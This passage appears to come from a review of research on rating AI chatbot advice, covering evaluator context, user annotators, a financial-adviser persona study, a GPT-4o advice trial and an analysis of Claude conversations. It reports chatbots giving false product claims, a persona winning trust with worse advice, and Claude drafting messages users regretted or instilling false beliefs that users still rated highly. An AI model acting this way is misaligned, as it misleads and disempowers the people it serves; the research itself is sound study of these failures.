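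Evaluators can rate the same advice very differently when they know more about the user. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) examines health and finance advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, written for user profiles with different degrees of vulnerability. For the most vulnerable users, evaluators who did not know the user's circumstances rated the advice 5 out of 7 for safety, while those who did rated identical advice 3 out of 7, or "somewhat unsafe". For example, a plan to save money by spending less on food looks sensible until the evaluator learns that the user has had an eating disorder.

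The researchers added details of the user's situation to the question, first those that users said they would disclose and then those that professionals considered relevant to safety. Neither set closed the gap between the two kinds of evaluator, so the researchers recommend judging each answer against a range of user profiles.

Users can also judge the answers themselves. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) discusses how to train on such choices. Users know why they asked, but they have no obligation to choose carefully. The researchers therefore estimate how attentive each user is and filter the data accordingly.

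Even attentive people don't always make the same judgment twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, but 58.6% of the time, not far above chance, when they had called it slightly better. So some people who change their rating after acting on advice would have changed it anyway. But random changes mostly cancel out in an average, so they can't explain the drop from 3.74 to 2.65 among the online shoppers.

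An annotator who can read the television's specifications will notice the false claim about 8K, but the customer depends on the chatbot for that information. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) found that users can even prefer the worse adviser. Their 64 participants each followed invented investor profiles, such as a cautious person who wants regular dividends. After discussing several companies with a chatbot, participants rated each company as an investment, and the researchers compared their rankings with an expert's.

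Participants were more satisfied with an extroverted adviser than with a conscientious one and felt more emotional trust in it, although its advice was worse. The two personalities differed in several traits, and the instructions for the extroverted adviser also asked for low conscientiousness, so extroversion itself may not have made the advice worse. The participants were playing a role and had no savings at risk. Still, a developer who trained on their satisfaction would have moved towards the adviser that gave worse advice.

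### After people have acted on the advice

Shopping advice has a quick and clear result. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examined more personal advice in a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group discussed hobbies with it. Participants rated the conversation straight afterwards, and about 95% returned two to three weeks later to report what they had done and how they felt.

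About 76% of participants who received personal advice said they followed it, compared with 60% in the control group. Participants who had intended to follow the advice were more likely to do so. Their first ratings of how safe, concrete or valuable it was had no clear additional link to whether they followed it.

On a five-point scale, people who followed the advice rated its effect on how they felt roughly one point higher than people who didn't. The difference was just as large for advice about hobbies, so it doesn't show that the personal advice worked. Overall ratings of the two kinds of advice were also indistinguishable. Personal advice left people feeling slightly worse on the day than a chat about hobbies did, and no better or worse at the follow-up.

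A rating given after acting on advice can also mislead, because it reflects the real outcome but not what would have happened without the advice. People who carry out a plan may already be more motivated, and may credit the chatbot with an improvement that would have come anyway. Luettgau and colleagues could see this only because they had a control group. An outside reviewer would probably have approved of the conversations too, since only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages contained potentially harmful advice, and a filter removed those before anyone read them.

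People's first impressions of a chatbot's help sometimes last. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), 61.7% of people who discussed a breakup with a chatbot reported a sudden insight that day, compared with 19.3% of a control group. A week later, the figures among those who replied were 55.7% and 22.8%. People who found the session useless may have been less likely to reply, and an insight isn't the same as a good decision. But the result suggests that immediate reports are more dependable when they are about something the person has already experienced than when they are about a future purchase.

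*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had marked with a thumbs up or down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions, such as those in which Claude wrote complete messages for them to send to a partner.

The share of positive ratings was well below average when the conversation showed that a user had acted against their values or adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own. Some users had sent a message Claude drafted and then regretted it, writing "it wasn't me". This looks like the shoppers' change of heart, but the evidence is weaker because Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations, not the same person's ratings before and after. They also used expressions of regret to help identify these cases, which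 partly explains the low ratings.

They also tested one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not much change how common disempowering answers were, so the ordinary training signal neither strongly encouraged the problem nor corrected it.

Users who had come to believe something false because of Claude still gave a thumbs up more often than average. They had experienced the result of the conversation without recognising that it was bad. Asking for their ratings later would not help unless something exposed the false belief. A simulated outcome could expose it in advance, for example by showing a user how an accusation based on the belief would be disproved, as long as the user trusted the simulation more than the chatbot.
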